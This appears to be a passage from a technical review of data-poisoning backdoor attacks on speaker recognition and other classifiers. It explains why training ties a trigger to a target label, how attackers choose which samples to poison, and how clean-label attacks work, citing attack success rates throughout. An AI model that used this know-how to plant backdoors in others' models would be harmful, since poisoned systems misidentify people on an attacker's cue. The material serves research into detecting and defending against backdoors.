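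Yang and colleagues argue against ranking images one by one, because the highest-ranked images may all be alike. Their method, which picks typical images from different parts of the data, raised the success rate with 20 images to 98.3%. Variety alone did not help, since a version that tried to cover even the most unusual images reached only about 51%, well below random selection. Li and colleagues also found that similar images were a problem. They ranked images by how sharply the loss changed around them, and taking only the best-ranked ones did worse than choosing at random. Drawing at random from a larger pool of well-ranked images worked better.

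Selection also helps less when the attacker can access only part of the training data. In Li and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, random selection had an average success rate of 87.1%. Xia and colleagues' earlier method raised this to 92.3% when the attacker could choose from the whole training set, but to only 89.7% with access to a quarter of it.

The gains are even smaller outside images. In Li and colleagues' experiments on news articles, selection added about one percentage point. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) reports almost no difference between Xia and colleagues' method and random selection for pretrained text models that the victim only fine-tunes. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) found that models of computer code forgot no poisoned example more than twice, so a selection method based on forgetting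 has less information to tell the examples apart.

The closest evidence for audio comes from ESC-50, a collection of 2,000 environmental sounds in 50 classes. Li and colleagues put a mark in one corner of the spectrogram, a picture of the energy at each frequency over time, and relabelled the altered sounds as "airplane". Selection raised the attack success rate from 77.0% to 80.1% at a mixing ratio of 6%, and from 79.2% to 81.7% at 8%.

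Nobody appears to have published a similar test on speaker models with a poison-only attacker. Zhao and colleagues did compare three ways of choosing recordings for their attack on speaker verification: random recordings of the attacker, a fixed set, or one recording copied many times. At low poisoning rates, the fixed set and the copied recording worked better, which they attribute to the model having fewer recordings to memorise. But those recordings are themselves the trigger, so the experiment tests the effect of varying the trigger and doesn't show which of other people's recordings would be most useful to alter.

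Choosing which recordings to poison would do little to raise the attack success rate in experiments like those of Xiong and colleagues, where random selection at 5% already gives more than 94%. It could still reduce the number of recordings the attacker needs to alter. If the largest white-box reduction on CIFAR-10, 53%, applied to the example with 250 speakers, that number would fall from 1,250 to about 590. The target's class would still be nearly seven times its original size.

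## Why does ordinary training tie the trigger to the target speaker?

In the example with 250 speakers, the attacker added the trigger to a random 5% of the recordings and relabelled them "Ana". On average, five of Ben's 100 recordings now contain the trigger and carry Ana's name. The victim trains a network on the whole collection with ordinary training software. The network still learns to link the trigger to Ana, because the trigger is the easiest way to predict the false labels and relying on it adds almost no error on normal recordings.

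### One loss, two tasks

As before, the training loss has one part for the unaltered recordings $R$ and one for the altered recordings $S$, which carry the target speaker's label $t$. Averaged over all $N$ files, with a poisoning rate of $\rho = |S|/N$, it is

$$\bar{L}(\theta) = (1-\rho)\,\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{(x,y)\in R} L_\theta(x,y) \;+\; \rho\,\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S} L_\theta(g(x),t)$$

The loss on clean recordings falls as the model gets better at recognising people by their voices, and the loss on poisoned recordings falls as the model gives the target speaker a higher probability whenever the trigger is present, whoever is talking.

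Several research groups describe a backdoor as a second learning task. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) compares it with multi-task learning, in which one network usually has a separate output layer for each task. A backdoored model performs both tasks through the same output layer. The attacker in that paper is stronger than a poison-only attacker because they tamper with the code that computes the loss and can rebalance the two tasks during training. A poison-only attacker can set the balance only through the number of files they alter. Ye and colleagues describe their speed-based attack on speaker recognition similarly, with clean recordings linking each voice to its true speaker and poisoned recordings linking the trigger to the attacker's label.

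### How much loss can the trigger remove?

Consider a model that ignores the trigger. To this model, all 100 of Ben's recordings sound like Ben, but 95 have the label "Ben" and five have the label "Ana". If it cannot tell the five from the rest, it has to give the same probabilities every time, and the best choice is 0.95 for Ben and 0.05 for Ana. The average loss on Ben's voice is then

$$-(0.95\ln 0.95 + 0.05\ln 0.05) \approx 0.20 \text{ nats}$$

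This loss is the entropy of a 95/5 split, and further training cannot reduce it while the model ignores the trigger. Each of the five relabelled recordings has a loss of 3.00 nats (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), and together they account for three quarters of the total.

A model that uses the trigger can give Ben a probability near one for the 95 recordings and Ana a probability near one for the other five, so its average loss can approach zero. The same holds for the other 248 speakers whose recordings the attacker relabelled. At a poisoning rate of 0.6%, using the trigger can lower the loss by only about 0.037 nats per recording. That is still nearly a fifth of the reduction at 5%, with less than an eighth as much poison.

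The calculation does not account for memorisation. A large network can also reduce the loss by memorising individual recordings with their false labels, without using the trigger. It would have to do this separately for each of about 1,245 relabelled recordings, whereas a single rule about the trigger covers them all. Memorisation would not affect new recordings, so it would not help the attacker and cannot explain high attack success rates on test recordings.

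### A model with two speakers and one trigger

To see how training finds the rule, suppose the only possible answers are "Ben" and "Ana". Ben's voice alone gives "Ben" a score, or logit, 5 points higher than "Ana". The trigger, when present, adds $w$ to the score for "Ana". Training starts with $w$ at zero and can change only $w$.

For a triggered recording of Ben with the label "Ana", the loss and its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with $w$, are

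$$L(w) = \ln\left(1+e^{5-w}\right), \qquad \frac{dL}{dw} = -\frac{1}{1+e^{\,w-5}}$$

The gradient is negative for every value of $w$, so increasing $w$ always reduces the loss.

| $w$ | Probability of "Ana" | Loss | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007 | 5.01 | 0.993 |
| 2.5 | 0.076 | 2.58 | 0.924 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.69 | 0.500 |
| 7.5 | 0.924 | 0.079 | 0.076 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

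At the start, increasing $w$ by one point reduces the loss on the triggered recording by almost one nat. The gradient stays large until $w=5$, where the trigger begins to outweigh the voice, and then shrinks. Averaging over the whole dataset multiplies the gradient by the poisoning rate, so at a 5% rate it starts at about 0.05. A low poisoning rate therefore slows the growth of $w$ but does not reverse it.

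Training on normal recordings of Ben does not undo the change in $w$, because those recordings lack the trigger and their scores do not depend on $w$. Their loss is $\ln(1+e^{-5}) = 0.007$ whether $w$ is 0 or 10, and its gradient with respect to $w$ is exactly zero.

The model could also reduce the poisoned loss by raising Ana's score by an amount $b$ for every recording, with or without the trigger. Unlike increasing $w$, this raises the loss on the normal recordings, because each becomes a little more likely to get the wrong name. If training could change only $b$, then with 5% of Ben's recordings relabelled, $b$ would settle at about 2.06. That gives "Ana" a probability of 5% for everything Ben says and an average loss of 0.20 nats, the minimum for a model that ignores the trigger. When both numbers can change, $w$ keeps growing until it can account for the false labels by itself. The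 poisoned recordings then have almost no further effect on $b$, and training on the normal recordings lowers it again. The trained model therefore raises Ana's score only when the trigger is present.

### Why normal accuracy survives

In the small model, a normal test recording gets the same scores as it would without $w$, so the backdoor costs no accuracy at all. A deep network is messier, because the same weights process voices and triggers. A training step that reduces the poisoned loss could, in principle, increase the clean loss. If the step has size $\eta$ and follows the gradient of the poisoned loss, the clean loss changes by approximately

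$$\Delta L_{\text{clean}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{clean}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{poisoned}}$$

When the two gradients are at right angles, their product is zero and the step leaves the clean loss almost unchanged. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites earlier research that identified this orthogonality as a key property of backdoor attacks. The same research argued that an almost perfectly poisoned network implements its backdoor as an affine map, which is a linear transformation plus a constant shift. Adding $w$ to one score is a simple example. But neither property is required for a backdoor, since *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that existing defences are particularly vulnerable to attacks in which either one is weak.

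The argument also depends on normal recordings lacking the trigger. Training recordings that contain the trigger but keep their true labels push $w$ down. Suppose nine in ten triggered recordings of Ben have the label "Ana" and one in ten has the label "Ben". Training then stops at $w = 5 + \ln 9 \approx 7.2$, where the probability of "Ana" is 0.9. With equal numbers of each label, it stops at $w=5$, where the probability is 0.5. Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, described the same conflict in image models and found that it weakens the backdoor. Data augmentation that resembles the trigger could therefore hinder an attack on speech. A dataset in which the trigger occurs naturally might also hinder it, such as one with many fast talkers when the trigger is a faster speed.

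### Why the rule extends to new voices

The trigger adds $w$ to Ana's score no matter who is talking. If a speaker's voice alone puts their score $v$ points above Ana's, the probability of "Ana" for a triggered recording is $1/(1+e^{v-w})$. With $w=10$, this probability is 0.88 when $v=8$ but only 0.12 when $v=12$. The trigger therefore works on any voice that puts another speaker less than $w$ points above Ana, including voices that were not in the training set. A stranger's voice matches none of the known speakers especially well, so its evidence for any one of them should usually be weaker, which would make the trigger more likely to work.

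A real network can add a different amount for each voice. If the attacker had altered only Ben's recordings, the network could have learned that Ben's voice with the trigger means "Ana", and treated everyone else as before. Such a narrow rule fits poorly when the attacker selects recordings at random, because the altered recordings then come from all the speakers and have almost nothing in common except the trigger and the label "Ana".

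A network can learn this kind of link without an attacker. If one celebrity always gave interviews in a studio with humming equipment, a network could reduce its loss by linking the hum to that person. Researchers call this shortcut learning, where a model relies on an easy cue that predicts the training labels but has nothing to do with the task. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that, without further assumptions, the distinction between a trigger and a natural feature of the data is "largely artificial". They suggest assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, since an attacker could use any stronger natural feature as a more effective trigger.

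### How quickly do models learn the trigger?

If the trigger is such an easy cue, a model should learn it before it learns most of the normal task. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, tested this on CIFAR-10 by poisoning 10% of the images with each of nine attacks in turn and recording the loss on clean and poisoned images separately. For all nine, the poisoned loss fell faster than the clean loss in the first few epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). For six, it was almost zero after two epochs. It fell somewhat more slowly for two attacks that work on a network's internal features rather than directly on pixels, but still faster than the clean loss.

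Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard the two tasks are. Normal datasets contain hard examples, such as unusual views of a cat, that take a network many epochs to fit, while the attacker supplies one explicit link between a pattern and a class. They also found that the loss on poisoned examples fell faster for more successful attacks and at higher poisoning rates. In their view, fast learning is a weakness of backdoors but also a requirement, because an attack whose trigger was hard to learn would fail or need far more poison.

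However, these curves are averages. Some poisoned images kept a high loss while the average fell, and after about 20 epochs many clean images also had a low loss. A low loss therefore does not identify a poisoned example with certainty, which is a problem for defences that rely on learning speed.

In *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defences on image models, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a different network on CIFAR-10 with three attacks, varying the poisoning rate and the strength of the trigger. The poisoned loss usually fell much faster than the clean loss, especially with more poison or a stronger trigger. But in some runs with the small corner patch from *BadNets*, the poisoned loss fell more slowly, although the attack eventually succeeded. The researchers suspect that data augmentation was responsible, because random changes to the images can easily damage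 such a small patch. This would also explain why the exception did not appear in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, where the experiments used no augmentation on the grounds that it hinders backdoors.

Guo and colleagues similarly found that models often learned normal images before they learned weak backdoors, meaning those with a small trigger, a low poisoning rate or conflicting labels on the triggered images. Networks therefore learn triggers at very different speeds, but slow learning does not prevent a backdoor. As long as the false labels contribute to the loss, the network can still reduce that loss in further training by learning to use the trigger.

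The gradients explain why learning is usually fast. For each weight in the network, Wu and colleagues measured how well the gradients from different training images agreed, using a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{gradient signal-to-noise ratio} = \frac{(\text{mean gradient})^2}{\text{variance of the gradient}}$$

For an attack that blends a faint second picture into each poisoned image, this ratio was much higher for poisoned images than for clean ones at every poisoning rate and trigger strength tested, especially early in training. The poisoned images all push the network towards the same class, while the clean images push it towards ten different ones. The poisoned images also produced larger gradients. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, however, there were too few poisoned images for their gradients to dominate training.

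*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes the same effect as a sum of gradients. An unchanging trigger produces nearly the same gradient in each of $n$ poisoned examples, so the sum is about $n$ times the gradient of one. If the gradients pointed in unrelated directions, their sum would be only about $\sqrt{n}$ times as long as one of them, and a hundred poisoned examples would have ten times the effect of one instead of a hundred times.

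Speaker datasets should strengthen this effect, because each voice has so few recordings. In the example with 250 speakers, the training set has about 95 normal recordings of Ben's voice and 1,250 recordings with the trigger, 13 times as many. Even at a poisoning rate of 0.6%, the trigger appears in 150 recordings, about one and a half times as many as any single voice. The trigger also varies far less between recordings than a voice does. These counts alone cannot predict how many times faster a speaker model would learn the trigger, because networks share much of what they learn across voices.

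### What makes the link easier or harder to learn?

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, studied this by adding the poisoned loss gradually:

$$L(\text{clean data}) + \beta\,L(\text{poisoned data}) + \lambda\,\Omega$$

They raised $\beta$ from 0, which leaves out the poison, to 1, which gives it full weight, and measured how steeply the loss on triggered test images fell. A steep fall means the model learns the backdoor easily. The slope depended on the share of poisoned examples, the size of the trigger and the complexity of the model. The last term is regularisation, a penalty $\Omega$ on large weights with strength $\lambda$. Stronger regularisation makes a model simpler, and they found settings at which the model classified normal images accurately but the backdoor failed.

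The small model with Ben and Ana behaves the same way. If we add a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$ and keep Ben's advantage fixed at 5 points, training stops where the pull of the poisoned recordings equals that of the penalty, $\rho/(1+e^{w-5}) = \lambda w$. For $w$ to exceed 5, $\lambda$ must be less than $\rho/10$, which is 0.005 at a poisoning rate of 5%. With a stronger penalty, the model still outputs "Ben" when the trigger is present.

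It is uncertain whether such a safe setting exists for speaker identification. Cinà and colleagues worked mostly with simple classifiers that distinguished two classes of image, so each classifier had hundreds of examples of each class to learn from. In the example with 250 speakers, far more recordings contain the trigger than contain any one voice, so increasing the penalty might weaken the model's recognition of voices before it suppresses the trigger.

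Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, give a more general theory. Their attacker adds a fixed vector to a random share $\rho$ of the inputs and relabels them as one of two classes. A successful attack, by their definition, is one in which the poisoned model does about as well on both clean and triggered inputs as a clean model does on clean inputs. They identify three factors that decide this: the poisoning rate, the direction and length of the trigger vector, and the distribution of the clean data. Of these, only the poisoning rate appears by itself in their upper bounds on the expected error:

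$$r_{\text{clean}} \le \frac{r_{\text{mix}}}{1-\rho} + C\left(\frac{h}{1-\rho}\right)^{a}, \qquad r_{\text{triggered}} \le \frac{r_{\text{mix}}}{\rho} + C\left(\frac{h}{\rho}\right)^{a}$$

Here $r_{\text{mix}}$ is the model's error on new data that contain the same share of poison, and $C$ and $a$ are constants that depend on the error measure. The quantity $h$ depends on both the trigger and the clean data. It is the probability that a clean input lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average, measured in the trigger's direction. When $h$ is near zero, the trigger moves inputs to a region where clean data almost never occur. A sufficiently flexible model can then learn one rule for that region and another for everywhere else.

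The bounds also show why the poisoning rate affects the two goals differently. At a rate of 5%, the factor $1/(1-\rho)$ is about 1.05, so the guarantee for clean inputs is almost as good as it would be without poison. The guarantee for triggered inputs is much weaker, with a factor $1/\rho$ of 20, because the model has trained on so few poisoned examples.

Wang and colleagues show that if the data in each class follow a Gaussian distribution, the best direction for a trigger of fixed length is the one in which clean data vary least. The required length grows slowly with the size of the training set, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of examples. If the data do not vary in some direction, a trigger in that direction can be arbitrarily small and still succeed. Wang and colleagues offer this as an explanation for triggers that people cannot perceive.

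The theory was tested on simulated points in two dimensions, with 100 training examples and a poisoning rate of 20%. Longer triggers led to fewer errors, and the attack worked best when the trigger pointed at right angles to the line between the two class averages. The points also varied least in that direction, so the simulation cannot show which property mattered.

### Can a trigger be too strong?

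In Wang and colleagues' theory, a stronger trigger always makes the attack more successful. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, found that this is no longer true if only the training trigger's strength changes. They kept the test trigger fixed and varied the strength $\alpha$ of the training trigger, because an attacker can edit training images as heavily as they like but can make a sticker on a real stop sign only so large.

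They studied linear models, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold. The important quantity is the model's alignment with the trigger, the amount by which one unit of the trigger changes the model's score. When the model minimises squared error, the alignment follows

$$h(\alpha) \approx \frac{A\alpha}{B + C\alpha^2}$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are positive numbers that depend on the data, the poisoning rate and the regularisation. For a weak trigger, the term $C\alpha^2$ is negligible and the alignment grows in proportion to $\alpha$. For a strong one, that term dominates and the alignment shrinks in proportion to $1/\alpha$. The peak is at $\alpha = \sqrt{B/C}$. At twice the strength of the peak, the alignment is 80% of its maximum, and at ten times the strength it is about 20%.

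The example of Ben and Ana shows why. Suppose a training trigger of strength $\alpha$ adds $\alpha w$ to Ana's score, and training more or less stops once this amount reaches 10. With $\alpha=1$, training stops at $w=10$, so a test trigger of strength 1 adds 10 points, which easily outweighs Ben's 5. With $\alpha=10$, training stops at $w=1$, so the same test trigger adds only one point and the model still outputs "Ben". A very weak training trigger also fails, because with $\alpha=0.1$, $w$ would have to reach 100, and regularisation penalises weights that large.

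Normal accuracy, by contrast, improves as the training trigger gets stronger. The model needs very little weight to separate strongly triggered examples, so their false labels no longer distort what it learns from the clean data. This gain appears only when the number of input dimensions is comparable to the number of training examples, because random error in the weights then makes up a noticeable part of the model's variation. For two classes of CIFAR-10, Flynn and colleagues calculated that this random error accounted for about 20% of the variance in the model's scores, and the trigger for less than 0.5%.

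They also found, as Wang and colleagues had, that low-variance directions are the most vulnerable. A classifier gets little information from a direction in which the clean data hardly vary, so those data do little to counteract a new weight there.

The proofs rest on strong assumptions: a linear model, a Gaussian distribution for each class, a fixed test trigger, and a trigger direction nearly unrelated to the difference between the classes. However, Flynn and colleagues saw the same three patterns when they trained ResNet-18, a deep image network, on two classes of CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned. In related tests of different trigger strengths in *BackdoorBench*, models that managed to learn a weak training trigger responded to a wider range of test triggers.

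Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, add something that linear models lack, the ability to learn new features. They analyse a single artificial neuron whose output is

$$f(x) = w^\top x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u^\top x)^2 + c$$

The squared term is large for inputs far out in the direction $u$. Training on clean data sets its coefficient $\beta$ to zero, but poison makes $\beta$ non-zero and turns the squared term into a trigger detector, provided that $u$ points at least partly in the trigger's direction. For a small poisoned share $\pi$ of the source class, clean accuracy changes by an amount of order $\pi^2$, because the first-order effects on the two classes cancel.

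The detector lets an attacker with little poison use a much weaker trigger. In a linear model, the required trigger strength is proportional to $\pi^{-1/2}$, so an attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong. With the learned detector, it is proportional to $\pi^{-1/4}$, so the trigger needs to be only 3.2 times as strong. On data modelled on handwritten threes and eights, with 1% of one class poisoned, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the detector and 15% without it. The calculation assumes that $u$ already points in the ideal direction. When Seddik and Seddik let training choose the direction, its overlap with the trigger reached 60% to 95% of the maximum.

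In this model, strengthening the trigger never makes the attack fail. The success rate levels off just below 100% because the trigger is equally strong in training and testing, as in Wang and colleagues' theory. The formula for the required strength favours low-variance directions, which is the opposite of the claim in the accompanying text.

### Do the theories apply to speaker models?

All three theories describe models with two classes and a trigger that adds the same vector to every input. A speaker recognition model distinguishes hundreds or thousands of people, and a trigger such as speeding up the audio changes each recording differently. The experiments accompanying the theories use simulated data and images, not speech.

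The part of a speaker model that most closely matches Wang and colleagues' theory is the final layer, which computes each speaker's score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. Their theory allows such an embedding as input. If a trigger moved all embeddings by roughly the same vector, training the final layer would be much like the problem they analyse. But their theory treats the embeddings as given, whereas in a poisoned speaker model the false labels also shape the layers that compute them. Training can therefore create a direction for the trigger that a clean model would not have. The neuron that Seddik and Seddik analyse is a very simple example of this.

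The general pattern may well apply to speaker models, so a trigger should be easier to learn if it is consistent, rare in normal speech and unrelated to the differences between voices. The exact formulas are much less likely to apply, so they are a poor basis for calculating a safe poisoning rate or the strength at which a trigger stops working. Most speech experiments use the same trigger in training and testing, and in that case the theories predict that a stronger trigger won't reduce the attack's success. Flynn and colleagues' peak could matter when an attacker plays the trigger through a loudspeaker, because the room and the microphone may make it weaker than it was in the training data.

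## How do we know that the trigger and the false label cause the effect?

A high attack success rate fits the gradient explanation, but it could also have other causes. For example, the target's class in a poisoned training set is far larger than any other, so a model might predict the target for any unusual recording. Researchers have tested speaker models by changing one property of the test recordings while keeping the trained model fixed, and by training new models with different links between triggers and labels.

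### Removing one part of the trigger at a time

Any sound is a sum of waves of different frequencies. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position in its cycle at a given moment. The trigger that Xiong and colleagues used delays some frequencies slightly more than others, which changes the phase and ideally leaves the magnitude alone. They gave one backdoored ECAPA-TDNN 1,000 recordings from speakers other than the target, in four versions:

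| Version of the recordings | Share named as the target |
|---|---|
| Only the phase change kept | 99.8% |
| Only the magnitude kept | 0.3% |
| Phase change undone | 0.1% |
| Unaltered | 0.2% |

The network, its weights, the speakers and their words were the same each time, so they cannot explain why the model predicted the target 998 times in one version and once in another. The phase change is enough to activate the backdoor, which does not work without it.

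The third version is the most informative. Xiong and colleagues added the trigger and then cancelled it, so these recordings went through more processing than ordinary triggered ones. If the model had been reacting to a side effect of the processing, it should have kept naming the target. The magnitude test is weaker evidence, because a trigger that hardly affects the magnitude leaves a nearly clean recording once the phase change is removed. The three low figures represent one, two and three recordings, and random guessing among 251 speakers would name the target about four times in 1,000.

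ECAPA-TDNN can respond to phase even though its spectral features record only energy, because the trigger moves some energy into later windows, where the network can detect it. The published settings imply a delay of about 12 milliseconds at the frequency where the trigger is strongest, which is longer than the usual step between windows.

### Near misses fail

Xiong and colleagues also tested the same model with triggers that differed from the one in the training data. The original trigger had an attack success rate of 98.7%. The rate fell to 0.9% when they lowered the trigger's central frequency by an eighth, to 1.5% when they raised it by an eighth, and to zero with larger shifts.

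When the trigger was at the wrong frequency, the model almost never named the target, even though the training set had a surplus of recordings under the target's name. This is strong evidence against the idea that the model names the target whenever a recording sounds odd, because a trigger at the wrong frequency should make a recording about as unusual as one at the right frequency. Xiong and colleagues found that the attack worked over a broad range of frequencies when they trained a new model for each, so the network could have learned others. This model responded to only one frequency because no other was used in its poisoned recordings.

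The attack succeeded less often when the test trigger was weaker, meaning its delay was shorter than in training. The success rate was 94.4% at 80% of the training delay, 67.9% at 60% and 16.6% at 40%. Longer delays did not weaken the attack, with success rates of 99.8% at 120% and 99.9% at 140%. The toy model with Ben and Ana behaves similarly, because a stronger test trigger adds more to the target's score.

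All of these tests used one trigger and one trained model. In *STEP*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide broader but less precise evidence from seven attacks on an x-vector network that identified 251 speakers. They mixed each test recording with speech from other recordings. This often changes which speaker the model names for a normal recording, because the model receives two conflicting voices. When the trigger was a fixed tone or a clip of environmental sound, the model tended to keep naming the target speaker whatever speech they added. This tendency was weaker for triggers that transform the whole recording, such as a particular room's echo, perhaps because the added speech lacks the transformation.

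Distorting a triggered recording, for example with noise or a change of speed, tended to change which speaker the model named. Wang and colleagues interpret this to mean that the distortion damaged the trigger, so the model went back to naming the true speaker. However, their method records only whether the name changed, so it can't confirm that the new name was correct.

Another useful test is to give triggered recordings to a model trained on clean data. The main results of Xiong and colleagues, Ye and colleagues, and Cai and colleagues don't include this test. Koffas, Pajola and colleagues (2022) ran it in *Going In Style* on models that recognise 30 spoken words, using triggers made from guitar effects. The two most disruptive effects caused clean models to choose a wrong word about 70% of the time.

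A heavy trigger can therefore cause many errors without a backdoor, but those errors usually don't produce the attacker's word. If they were spread evenly over the 29 wrong words, the attacker's word would get only 2.4% of the recordings. Reporting how often a clean model outputs the target on triggered recordings would show how often the trigger alone produces the attacker's result in each attack, and it would take little work.

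### What a plot of the embeddings adds

Ye and colleagues used t-SNE to plot how a RawNet3 model backdoored with their speed-change attack, *Speed Master*, represents recordings from ten VoxCeleb1 speakers. This method draws vectors of many numbers as points on a flat page and tries to keep close neighbours together. The normal recordings form a separate cluster for each speaker, while the poisoned ones cluster together regardless of who is talking. We would expect this if the network had learned to give the speed change more weight than the voice.

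The plot is weak evidence of the cause, though, because t-SNE does not reliably preserve the sizes of clusters or the distances between them. Ye and colleagues also give no numerical measure of how tightly the poisoned recordings cluster, and the plot covers only ten of the 1,251 speakers in VoxCeleb1.

A more serious problem is that there is no matching plot for a clean model. A change of speed affects every voice in a similar way, so a clean model might also place the altered recordings near one another. Besides, the cluster is not very surprising, because the model identified more than 99% of triggered recordings as the target. Its final layer can do this only if their embeddings lie where the target scores higher than every other speaker.

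### One sound with twenty names

To find out what the false labels do, researchers need to vary the link between triggers and labels. Fortier and colleagues did this with two poisoned versions of VoxCeleb2. The first was their 20-target attack, in which each target had its own click and a separate group of 250 speakers. In the second, all 20 targets shared one click.

| | Named the intended target | Named another of the 20 targets | Benign accuracy |
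|---|---|---|---|
| 20 different clicks | 75.40% | 0.17% | 91.56% |
| One shared click | 5.08% | 94.71% | 91.13% |

The shared click led the model to name one of the 20 targets in 99.79% of tests, although they made up only 0.33% of the 5,994 speakers on the list. Fortier and colleagues picked the targets by their position in the list, so only the attacker's labels set them apart from the other speakers. The model's benign accuracy was only about one percentage point below the clean model's 92.17%, so it did not favour these names in general.

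The average of 5.08% is about one in twenty, as we would expect if the click were equally good evidence for 20 names. But if Fortier and colleagues used the same test recordings for every target, the average would be about the same even if the model favoured some names. Each answer could match only one of the 20 targets, so the average would have to be about 99.79% divided by 20, or 5.0%.

Fortier and colleagues explain the result by saying that the model cannot tell the targets apart. It could have used the speaker's voice to do so, because each group of speakers always received the same false label. For example, it could have learned that the click means one target after Ben's voice and a different target after Chloe's. Each group made up about 4% of the speakers, so on a test set of all speakers, a perfect rule of this kind would have sent at least 4% of the recordings to every target.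 The actual share ranged from 0.89% to 14.87%. The model had learned which names went with the click, but it apparently made little use of the voice to choose between them.

The model hardly ever confused the separate clicks, even though they all had the same length and volume. However, they were less effective than the shared click, and the model assigned about 24% of the recordings to none of the 20 targets. This may be due to the amount of training, since the shared click occurred in about 20,700 poisoned segments and each separate click in only about 1,035.

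### What happens when the labels are true?

In clean-label poisoning, only the target's own recordings contain the trigger, so the trigger still predicts the target's label perfectly. If this were all that mattered, clean-label poisoning should work about as well as dirty-label poisoning.

In practice, the attack usually works less well with true labels. Cai and colleagues tested two triggers, one that varies the frequency of the speech in a regular pattern and one that varies its loudness. With false labels and 5% of the samples poisoned, their average attack success rates were 98.3% and 96.1% over four networks and two datasets. With true labels and 9% of the samples poisoned, the rates were 77% and 76%. Ye and colleagues report that *Speed Master* did poorly with true labels but give no figures.

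Cai and colleagues do not say what the 9% is a share of. It cannot be a share of all of VoxCeleb1, because an average speaker has only 0.08% of the recordings. It may be a share of the target's own recordings. If so, the attack used very little poison and 77% is a strong result. Or they may have used a much smaller set of speakers for this test. Success clearly dropped, but the experiment does not show how much of the drop comes from the labels and how much from the amount of poison.

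Koffas and colleagues compared true and false labels more systematically in their work on spoken words. They trained 432 poisoned models, four for every combination of six triggers, three networks, three poisoning rates up to 1%, and both kinds of label. False labels almost always gave a higher attack success rate, and only two of the six triggers were effective with true labels. The researchers suggest that relabelled recordings are easy to learn, even with a weak trigger, because they lie far from the target's normal recordings in the feature space. With true labels, only the trigger can make the poisoned recordings different from the normal ones.

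Cai and colleagues point to research on images that offers another explanation, in which the normal features of the target class interfere with learning the trigger. The toy model with Ben and Ana shows how this could happen. Suppose Ana's own voice gives her a lead of 5 points over Ben. For a triggered recording of Ana with the true label "Ana", the loss and its gradient with respect to the trigger's weight $w$ are

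$$L(w) = \ln\left(1+e^{-(5+w)}\right), \qquad \frac{dL}{dw} = -\frac{1}{1+e^{\,5+w}}$$

When $w$ is zero, the gradient's size is only about 0.007, because the model already gives the right answer for Ana's recording, leaving almost no error for the trigger to remove. The gradient for Ben's recording with the false label was 0.993, which is 148 times as large. The gradient for Ana's recording also shrinks as $w$ grows. If training takes small steps in proportion to the gradient, raising $w$ from 0 to 5, the value at which the trigger cancels Ben's lead, takes about 3,650 times as many steps with true labels as with false ones.

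The calculation, which implies that clean-label poisoning should barely work, assumes that the model can already recognise Ana's voice. At the start of training it cannot, so her lead is near zero and the gradient is 0.5 whether the label is true or false. A trigger that is easy to learn may therefore gain considerable weight before the model learns the voice, which could explain how Cai and colleagues reached 77%.

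The calculation also predicts that a clean-label attacker will benefit most from the target's most difficult recordings. If Ana's voice gives her a lead of only 1 point in a recording, the gradient is 0.27, about 40 times as large as with a lead of 5 points.

### Testing the explanation with difficult recordings

In *Clean Label Attacks Against SLU Systems*, Li Xinyuan, Joshi and colleagues (2024) tested a similar prediction on a model that interprets spoken commands. The trigger was a short car horn, and the attacker wanted the model to classify "activate" as "deactivate". For the clean-label attack, they also altered the "deactivate" recordings slightly so that a practice model would classify them as "activate". They then compared choosing recordings at random with choosing those that were hardest for the practice model to classify.

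| Share of eligible recordings poisoned | False labels | True labels, random recordings | True labels, hardest recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94.7% | 21.0% | 79.5% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 97.0% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 97.6% | 94.3% | 99.7% |

With 5% of recordings poisoned, choosing the hardest ones closed most of the gap between true and false labels. With 10% poisoned, the attack success rate was 99.8% for the hardest recordings but only 15.5% for the easiest. Both results fit the gradient explanation. With 1% poisoned, the attack success rate was 81.7% for false labels and 1.8% for true labels with random selection, so the labels mattered most when few recordings were poisoned.

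However, individual figures in this experiment are unreliable. Li Xinyuan and colleagues' best attack at a rate of 1.5% gave 99.3% in its first run. When they repeated it with ten different random seeds, it averaged 71.7%, with a standard deviation of 28.3 percentage points. This variation may explain the unexpected result at 5%, where the easiest recordings did better than random ones (35.1% against 21.0%).

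### Recent clean-label attacks on speech

Newer methods reduce the influence of the target's voice. In 2025, Cai and different co-authors published a clean-label attack on speech recognition that weakens the features a practice model uses to recognise the target class. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *DRL-CLBA*, tested this method on speaker recognition and compared it with their own. Their models had to choose among 50 known speakers, which is speaker identification, although they call it verification.

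Huang and colleagues alter the target's recordings until a practice model represents them almost the same way as other people's recordings that contain the trigger. A person still hears Ana, and the label "Ana" is still correct. For the network, however, the recording is close to a triggered recording of Ben labelled "Ana". If the alteration works, the gradient is nearly as large as with a false label.

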